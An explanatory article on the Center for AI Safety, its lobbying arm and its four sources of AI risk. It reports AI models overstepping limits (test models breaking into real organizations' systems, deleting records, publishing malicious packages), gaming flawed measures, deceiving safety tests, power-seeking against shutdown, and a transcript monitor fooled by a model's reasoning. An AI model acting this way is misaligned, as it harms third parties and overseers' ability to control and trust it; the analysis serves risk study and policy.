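# The Center for AI Safety's Policy Platform and Its Four Sources of AI Risk

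## The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is an American nonprofit in San Francisco that does research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, trains people to work in the field and argues for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, and Hendrycks directs it. CAIS became widely known in May 2023 through a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. A month later it published a paper that traces catastrophic AI risk to four sources: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states to rush, accidents inside the organizations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control. A separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies for laws. Together, the two organizations have developed a policy platform, which consists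 of the measures they ask governments to adopt and their reasons for each.

### Why there are two organizations

The split follows from American tax law. The Center for AI Safety (2025) states in its terms of use that it is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a category named for the section of the tax code that covers charities. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the charity must stay out of election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. Lobbying here means trying to sway legislators, or the public, on particular legislation, so these limits don't apply to CAIS's research papers, courses and general statement about extinction.

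The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare," organization. It may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose, and it may take some part in elections if that is not its main activity. Donations to it are not tax-deductible, according to Cause IQ's nonprofit database entry, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.

A charity can choose to have its lobbying measured on a fixed scale, which lets it spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million in all. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which carries a machine-written summary of the charity's 2024 tax filing, puts the CAIS operating budget at $7.2 million. On that figure, the scale would allow about $510,000. That year, the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237. If CAIS had bought the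 same services itself, the cost of its own staff's lobbying time would very probably have put it over the limit.

The Action Fund formed in July 2023 and registered as a federal lobbying organization that September. In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety dates the launch to that year because the fund formally opened in Washington in July 2024. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, gave the keynotes at the opening, which over 100 people attended. Having one speaker from each party fits the fund's description of itself as nonpartisan.

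Varun Krovi, the executive director, has run the Action Fund since it began. He was previously a chief of staff in Congress, and CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* credits him with a key role in shaping the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor plants. Hendrycks, whose outside business interests became an issue during the fight over a California bill, was the fund's unpaid president in 2024 and worked about five hours a week. The fund reported no related organization to the tax authorities that year, which by the form's definition means that neither the fund nor the Center controls the other.

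In practice the two work closely. CAIS published *Superintelligence Strategy* on 5 March 2025, and Krovi endorsed it the next day. In the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, he called it "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". Usually the charity supplies the analysis and the fund takes it to lawmakers, as they did here.

The CAIS Action Fund has also changed how it describes its purpose. In its returns for 2023 and 2024, it promised to promote "public policies at the federal and state levels" that reduce societal-scale risks from AI. On its website, it now says that it works to maintain American leadership in AI, a competitive goal that was not in the earlier description, and to protect against AI-related threats to national security. It no longer mentions the states in its mission.

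### Money

American nonprofits report their finances to the Internal Revenue Service each year on Form 990, and several websites republish the data. The most recent figures for both organizations are for 2024.

CAIS is larger than its Action Fund. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* reports that CAIS had revenue of $6,660,060, expenses of $816,760 and five employees in 2022, its first year. By 2024 its revenue had reached $10.2 million and its assets $12.6 million, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

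CAIS initially relied heavily on one donor, the Good Ventures Foundation, which is the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cause IQ lists a $5,160,000 grant from the foundation, which made up more than three quarters of CAIS's 2022 revenue if CAIS booked it all that year. Two years later, the funding base was broader. Impala reports that no funder supplied half or more, and names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the major ones. Both mainly manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which private donors recommend grants, so listing them as funders does not identify the original donors.

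The Action Fund began small, then grew about fivefold in a year. The 2023 figures below come from Intellispect and the 2024 figures from Siviq, both of which republish tax returns.

| Action Fund | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Cash at year's end | $606,431 | $1,887,441 |
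| Employees | 2 | 4 |

About a fifth of the fund's 2024 spending went to outside lobbyists, and nearly as much went to lawyers. The lobbying figure is a minimum, since it leaves out what the fund paid its own employees for time they spent on legislation. It also doesn't separate federal lobbying from lobbying in California, where the fund co-sponsored a major bill that year.

The Action Fund's best-documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major funder of work on AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* records $1.6 million from him through the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program for projects on humanity's long-term survival. That equals 45% of the contributions the Action Fund reported for the year, though some of the money may have arrived later. Tallinn gave another $1 million in 2024, probably to CAIS. Longterm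 Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* lists the Action Fund as the recipient, but the grant table behind the entry names the charity.

The public version of the fund's return withholds its donors' names, as the law allows. This is a common complaint about 501(c)(4) groups in AI politics. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accepts that transparency is arguably not vital for groups that hold events or run polls. It objects mainly to groups that pass money to super PACs, which are election committees that may raise unlimited sums but must normally disclose their donors. The objection has little force against the Action Fund based on its 2024 return, which reported no campaign activity and no grants.

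Other organizations have far more to spend than the Action Fund. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), about four times what the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists in all of 2024. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety, had more than $50 million in cash, according to one of its leaders cited in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The years differ, and a company's federal disclosure does not measure quite the same thing as a line on a nonprofit's tax return, but the gap is too wide for these differences to matter much. With four employees, the Action Fund could not outspend them, so its influence has had to come from its arguments, its signatories and its allies in Congress.

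### The terms of the debate

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Legislators who want to regulate such models need a measurable proxy for capability, and they usually choose **compute**, the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes more than 10^25 operations. Compute also appeals to regulators because it depends on chips, which are physical goods that governments can count, tax, track or stop at a border. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* argues that progress in AI relies on "a select set of highly specialized AI chips", and that the United States gets its own almost entirely from Taiwanese plants.

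Open weights make AI models harder to control. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users reach the model through the company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

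A **catastrophic** risk threatens harm on a huge scale, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a country's power supply. An **existential** risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. Most catastrophic risks are not existential, because humanity could recover from the harm. The two categories also call for different kinds of evidence, since researchers can study past pandemics and industrial disasters, but human extinction has no precedent. CAIS mostly uses the term "societal-scale risks", which covers both.

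A **threat model** is a belief about who or what would cause harm, by what means and against whom. The term comes from computer security. Two people can agree that AI might kill millions and still have different threat models. One may expect a terrorist with an engineered virus and the other a system that its makers can no longer switch off, so they will want different laws. CAIS's four sources of AI risk are a way to sort threat models by cause.

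### From a danger to a law

Any platform of this kind can be judged as a chain of four links: a danger, a cause of that danger, a measure that acts on the cause, and a law or agreement that puts the measure into effect. If one link fails, the proposal does not reduce the danger.

One of the Action Fund's current requests is a federal law that would require companies providing advanced AI models to verify who their users are and report suspicious ones, similar to the "know-your-customer" rules for banks. The fund is concerned that a malicious person could use such a model to launch a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid or a water system.

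The rule acts on the cause only where a provider stands between the attacker and the model, so it does nothing about an attacker who downloads open weights. It may not reach a provider in another country. If the attack came from an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, checks on customers would miss the cause. These gaps don't refute the rule, which might still stop many attackers, but they show that it covers only part of the danger.

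A second request, for the Chip Security Act, matches its evidence more closely than the first does. In its endorsement, the CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, and the bill would require a way to verify where such chips are. The connection between chip smuggling and catastrophe is harder to establish. The fund mentions missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, which are serious harms, but a reader who came to CAIS through the extinction statement has to ask how a smuggled chip leads to a catastrophe.

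Chains also break at the last link. California's SB 1047 had a danger, a cause and a measure, and the state's governor vetoed it.

### The main documents

- **May 2023:** the statement on AI risk, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* counts over 700 researchers and public figures among the signatories.
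- **June 2023:** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the CAIS paper that sets out the four sources and suggests measures against each.
- **February to September 2024:** SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and InfluenceWatch lists the Action Fund among its sponsors, which in California means outside groups that help to draft and promote a bill.
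- **5 March 2025:** *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which proposes that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
- **Current in late 2026:** the Action Fund's policy priorities, under four headings: chip manufacturing, compute security, malicious use and global cooperation.

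## Sorting the dangers of AI into four sources

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published a month after the extinction statement, sorts the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four sources. These are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal, because the trouble arises inside the AI system). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, all at CAIS, wrote the paper for the general public and included a fictional story for each source alongside the evidence.

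This way of classifying causes is credited to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who presented it at a workshop in 2016. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into a grid. The four columns are "on purpose", "by mistake", "environment" and "independently", and the two rows separate dangers that arise before the system is put to use from those that arise after.

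Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the rows and changed the "environment" column to mean competition. Yampolskiy's examples of an environmental cause had nothing to do with competition: a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware, and an AI that astronomers receive in a signal from space. A race leads people to build or release an AI system in a worse condition than they would have liked, so it causes harm less directly than the other three sources do.

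### Malicious use

In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They hoped to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means for a larger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give similar groups those means.

Their argument about skill starts from an estimate that about 30,000 people already have the training and access to create new pathogens. They hold that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so an AI assistant that made ten times as many people capable would make the danger ten times as great. That is true only if the newcomers are as likely to try, and as able to succeed, as the people who can already do it. Someone with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and hands-on experience, so the danger would probably grow by less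 than the number of people. But specialists pass through universities and employers that know them, and newcomers might not, so newcomers could be harder to spot.

Harm on this scale does not require malice either. If many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious one can determine whether it is released. Suppose twenty research groups could each publish the weights of a model that helps with biological weapons, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the average group is careful.

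Some people would release a dangerous system on purpose. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, somebody used it to build ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent instructed to destroy humanity. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to a few eminent researchers, including Richard Sutton, who think people should not resist AI succeeding them.

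The paper calls all of this "bottom-up" misuse and contrasts it with misuse from the top. A government that fears terrorists may reserve powerful AI for a trusted few, who would then control tools for surveillance, propaganda and policing that used to need the cooperation of millions of officials. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but a regime that ran on AI might never have such a moment. Restricting access therefore reduces bottom-up misuse but can worsen misuse from the top. The paper calls for a balance and suggests measures that could help strike it, including checks on who uses the most dangerous systems and legal liability for developers.

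The best recent evidence on the question of skill comes from computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The designers had not planted a way into this network, as they had in the small, weakly defended one that a model first beat in April. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker with such a system would need no expertise and little money.

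The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience at once, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

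The missing safeguards matter less than they seem to, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability. In 2026 it measured a narrower gap, which The Decoder put at about four months. The institute cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the leap that closed models made in the spring of 2026. If they do, a single reckless developer could irreversibly release an ability like the one in the December test.

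People are already trying to use AI to cause harm. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence campaigns and biological misuse. The skill barrier for cyberattacks is therefore falling. The tests on simulated networks cannot settle the claim about pandemics, because they include nothing like laboratory work.

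### AI race

Two companies may both want to test their models for another year but release them early because each expects the other to. More conscientious managers would face the same pressure, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call the cause structural.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with military competition. Autonomous weapons let a government attack without risking its own soldiers, which removes one of the main domestic restraints on war. Once one side's weapons decide at machine speed, commanders on the other side cannot keep up and have reason to automate as well. The last step is automatic retaliation. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He was right, but a machine that followed the protocol would have passed the warning on. They compare the danger to the Flash Crash of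 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a "flash war" between automated arsenals could do its damage before anyone found the fault.

Leaders might understand these risks and go ahead anyway. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives the example of a military that faces a 10% chance of losing control of a new AI weapon and a 99% chance of losing a war without it. If E is how bad extinction would be and D is how bad defeat would be, building the weapon is the better bet whenever 0.10 × E is smaller than 0.99 × D, or when defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. Many leaders in a desperate war would say that it is. This assumes, however, that the weapon removes the risk of defeat. If the enemy builds one too, both sides run the risk of extinction and neither gains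 an advantage.

Companies face a milder version. Ford rushed its Pinto to market in the 1970s with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision, and Boeing's hurry to match Airbus contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. For AI, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" quotes a Microsoft executive who wrote in 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The paper also describes a slower loss of control, without any accident, in which firms replace staff with cheaper AI systems, managers defer to systems that work faster than they can follow, and people lose the skills they would need to take control back.

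Hendrycks and colleagues expect natural selection to favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those with traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend it. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many kinds, base new models on successful old ones, and copy the ones that sell. A system that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more and spread further.

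An obvious reply is that people select AIs, as farmers select cattle, and could select for docility. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* answers that companies under pressure choose whatever competes best. So the disagreement is about how soon buyers and regulators notice bad behaviour and how much they punish it.

Evidence on this is harder to get than evidence on hacking, because nobody can compare the same industry with and without competition. In its September 2026 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic described a decision that comes close to the mechanism. It had trained two versions of a model, Claude Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training left out these exercises and penalized unnecessary questions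 to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. When it trained a copy of the model with more of them, the copy averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A developer with a strong interest in safety had chosen the more convenient model over the more restrained one, based on evidence it thought was reasonable. Competition may not have been the reason, since a company with no rivals would also want its product to be pleasant to use. This case is evidence that selection for convenience is real but can be resisted. Later Claude models behaved better, and Anthropic has promised not to accept such a compromise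 when training more powerful ones.

### Organizational risks

Hendrycks and colleagues chose three cases to show that an organization can cause a disaster without a competitor or an enemy. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in January 1986, after the space race had largely faded. The crew that mishandled a safety test at Chernobyl that April had no commercial rival. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk after a lapse in procedure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. The cases do not quite separate organizational failure from competition, because Hendrycks and colleagues also write that NASA's drive to keep up the pace of launches overrode its concern for safety, and a schedule can put much the same pressure on engineers as a rival does.

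Their explanation draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are a normal product of complex systems because the parts interact in ways no designer foresaw. Careful staff and good components therefore do not prevent every failure. For example, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for a critical valve, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed.

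AI is riskier than nuclear power in one respect, because engineers understand reactors well but nobody fully understands the inner workings of a large neural network. Small mistakes can have strange results. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while cleaning up their code, and the model they meant to make helpful and uplifting produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. AI is also easy to copy, so a leak stopped within an hour can still be impossible to undo.

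*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on research into organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous systems for years without a disaster. This research is in tension with Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable, but the paper uses both to argue that developers will have accidents and that good habits can stop an accident from growing into a catastrophe. It calls these habits safety culture. In a strong safety culture, staff treat safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it, leaders take it seriously, and anyone can report a problem without fear.

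*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes defences with the Swiss cheese model. Each layer, such as secure computers, outside testers or software that watches for unusual behaviour, has holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Four layers that each miss one hazard in ten would together miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently. If two of the layers always miss the same hazards, the figure rises to one in 1,000. Perrow's argument is a reason to expect such shared weaknesses, so one in 10,000 is a best case.

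Anthropic's own testing provided an example in 2026. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked fictional targets. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but an ordinary configuration error had left the connection open, and in four cases the models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

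Anthropic then checked which safeguards would have caught the first three cases. The misuse filters that ship with one of its released models would have stopped all three, but they were off during the tests, as is standard in such exercises. A filter for autonomous coding would have blocked two. An AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the case involving Mythos 5, because the model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitor that the attack was harmless. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Safeguards can therefore fail together for a reason that the simple multiplication leaves out, since the same mistaken belief misled both the model and its monitor.

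### Rogue AIs

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue AI as the one source of risk unique to AI. Oil spills and radioactive contamination are hard to clean up, but they do not resist the people who try, as a rogue AI might. The paper describes four mechanisms for this risk, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit are more speculative than the rest of their work in it.

Proxy gaming has the most examples. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train an AI system on a stand-in they can measure. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent learned to hit the same three targets over and over, scoring well without finishing the race. A healthcare program used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, the program selected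 fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. A more capable system has more ways to exploit a flawed measure, and a system that controls a power grid can do more damage by exploiting one than a system that plays a game.

Goal drift means that a system's goals change after its developers have set them. People want money because it buys things, and some come to want it for its own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that an AI system that learns from rewards could similarly begin to seek a condition for its own sake if that condition regularly accompanies success. The paper calls this its most speculative part. The idea applies only to systems that keep learning, or to a succession of models trained on one another's results.

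An AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because more money, computing power or access would help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it could not then fetch the coffee. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* reduces the argument to three premises, which it calls "plausible but not certain": people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, imperfectly controlled agents will be easier to build than fully controlled ones and still tempting to use, and some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people. Sceptics have most reason to doubt the third premise, because a system can pursue a goal competently within limits, as most employees do.

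Deception would hide the other three. Volkswagen designed engine software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI system that could recognize a safety test might behave well until the test was over, and its developers would believe they had succeeded. Training can encourage deception because people tend to reward answers they believe, including false ones.

Two results from 2026 bear on proxy gaming. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a real attack in which OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It gave the models it tested a task they could not complete honestly, and it made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs. Gaming a measure in training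 had apparently taught the model to cross boundaries in general, a step that the 2023 argument needed. However, both the model and the setting were artificial.

The second result concerns an ordinary product, GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither result shows a system seeking power for itself. There is much better evidence that AI systems overstep limits in pursuit of a task than that they acquire purposes of their own.

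### How one source feeds another

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the sources in separate chapters and then connect them. In their main example, competition between companies leads one of them to spend less on information security. One of its AI systems leaks as a result, giving someone with malicious intent a model that the company would never have sold them. Three of the four sources contribute to this disaster, and each makes the next more likely.

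A second chain of events leads to loss of control. A research team under pressure mistakes a general improvement in AI ability for a safety improvement. Capable models then arrive sooner, which intensifies competition and leaves less time to learn how to control them. In a third, military rivalry produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, which make any later loss of control deadlier.

The paper's invented stories also mix the four sources. Its story about malicious use begins when a startup's biology model leaks, which is an organizational failure. Its story about weak safety culture includes an executive who points out that competitors do even less, and it ends with terrorists stealing government secrets. The authors seem to have categorized each story by the lesson they wanted it to teach. They also call the four sources "proximate causes", meaning the causes nearest to the harm,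 but the race does not fit that description in their main example, where it comes first and the malicious actor comes last.

### Where to file the 2026 test incidents

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show what happens when someone has to assign an incident to only one of the four sources. They involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How it understood its situation |
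|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the real internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped on discovering the error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise |
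| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Treated the systems as part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, classified the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets believing that the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and reclassified the behaviour as misaligned, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

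Its experiments with Mythos 5 explain the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model, piece by piece, the information it had received during the incident. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized this about 1% of the time during the incident. The researchers also replayed the moment at which the model committed to the attack, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then remarked that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

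Classifying the incidents as organizational risks is useful because it directs attention to a fault that engineers can find and repair. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The classification also draws attention to the early Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to abandon its task but had no working way to do so.

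The label leaves out the model's own behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions there too, although there was no configuration error. A developer that had classified the earlier cases as a network fault would have repaired the network and learned nothing about the model's training.

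Someone who classified the incident under rogue AIs would look at training and find more to fix. Anthropic attributed part of the problem to a lack of training exercises in restraint and found that its newer models behaved better. In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

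But the cases fit the definition of a rogue AI poorly. The models pursued the tasks people had set them, did not try to hide what they did and did not work together. When researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when it took three more steps between the reminder and the harmful step. This looks more like single-mindedness than resistance. A less reassuring finding is that, when asked whether it might be causing real harm, the model admitted the possibility in 27% of answers if researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

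Both causes were necessary. On a closed network the models could have reached nobody, and with a more cautious model the open connection would have been only an embarrassment. An incident register or a law may require such a case to be reported under one heading, and whoever reports it must then choose which repair to emphasize. Asking about each of the four sources in turn works better. Asking about the race would have uncovered the decision to release the more convenient Mythos 5, and asking about malicious use would have brought up the safeguards, which were off because the exercises needed models willing to attack.

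Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company whose models misbehaved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

### Other ways to sort

Other schemes divide AI risk differently. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on AI policy, argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse left out structural risks. They said AI can make war or carelessness more likely by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if every system works and nobody misuses one. The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts and backed by about thirty governments, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in 2025 and kept those categories in its 2026 edition.

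*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects hundreds of risks from earlier lists. Like CAIS, the researchers started their causal scheme from Yampolskiy's grid, because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited. They then split the grid into three questions: whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

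| Scheme | Categories | Where the 2026 test incidents would go |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Organizational risks or rogue AIs |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, by mistake, environment, independently; each before or after deployment | By mistake, before deployment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents, misuse, structure | Accidents |
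| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions |
| *The AI risk repository* | Who caused it, whether they intended it, when it happened | An AI system, unintentionally, before deployment |

The three-part schemes classify the incidents easily because they have one category for all accidents. CAIS separates accidents caused by the organization from those caused by the machine, which makes the case harder to classify but is useful because different people repair networks and retrain models. The repository doesn't require choosing a single category, but it still requires deciding whether a person or an AI system was to blame, and here both were. Hendrycks later regrouped the dangers under three threats in the 2025 strategy paper.

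### Overlap and missing probabilities

Lists of this kind have long been criticised for overlapping categories, and their authors mostly concede the point. Yampolskiy wrote that most of the problems in his grid could go in several categories and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) treats overlap as an advantage, because a planner who looks for remedies category by category is less likely to miss a danger that appears in two of them. This is a fair defence of a checklist, but it does not help someone who has to count incidents, divide a budget or decide which agency is responsible, because the same event will be counted twice or handled by neither agency.

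Missing probabilities are a more serious problem for a policy platform. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes that Yampolskiy's grid is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, however likely or damaging. The CAIS scheme inherited this omission. CAIS explains that it follows the practice of risk management, which starts by asking what could go wrong, and acknowledges that some of its scenarios are more likely than others and that some exclude each other. That is a good reason to begin with a list, but a legislator with time for one bill needs to know which risk to address first.

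They do rank one source highest, writing that failure to coordinate and stop AI races would be the "most likely cause of an existential ...". They give no figure for this or the other sources. Elsewhere they suggest that society should bring existential risk from AI below 0.001% per century, but without an estimate of the present risk, nobody can tell how far it would have to fall.

Putting a number on each source would be difficult because a disaster can result from a chain of several sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous model, a company in a race has a 10% chance, and a leak leads to a catastrophe 5% of the time because a malicious actor gets the model. The race then raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, so ending the race would remove 80% of the risk. Preventing every leak would remove all of it, and so would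 stopping every malicious actor. These shares add up to 280% because the measures would prevent some of the same disasters. Separate probabilities for the four sources would likewise count the same disaster several times, so it is more useful to estimate how much risk a given measure would remove.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer both objections by arguing that the sources interact, so efforts to prevent extinction should not be confined to targeted work such as research on controlling AI systems. They call for broad measures that also address lesser and present-day harms, since a society that gets used to small failures may drift into large ones. Disinformation and the concentration of power are already doing damage, and either could help bring about a permanent dictatorship. A critic can reply that almost any reform counts as a measure against extinction on this reasoning, and that a platform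 that includes everything gives negotiators no guidance on what to give up.

The invented figures show when the broad approach would be better. On the single path from race to leak to misuse, better security removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and ending the race removes 0.4, so the targeted measure is better. If the race also leads to two other paths of the same size, one through automated warfare and one through the hurried release of a model that nobody can control, ending it removes 1.2 points and security still removes 0.5. The case for broad measures depends on how many paths start from the same cause and whether a law can address that cause. A single government can order its own companies to secure their models, but ending a race between states requires an agreement among rivals.

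## Matching a measure to each source: the 2023 recommendations

Hendrycks and colleagues end each of their four main chapters with suggestions, 24 in total. Ten address organizational risks, six address the AI race, four address malicious use, and four address rogue AIs. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had listed five proposals in its newsletter: a national AI regulator, clearer liability for harm, rules enforced by software inside AI chips, no AI in the launch of nuclear weapons, and more public money for safety research. All five reappear in the paper in some form, each linked to a source of risk.

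### Malicious use: access, biology and detection

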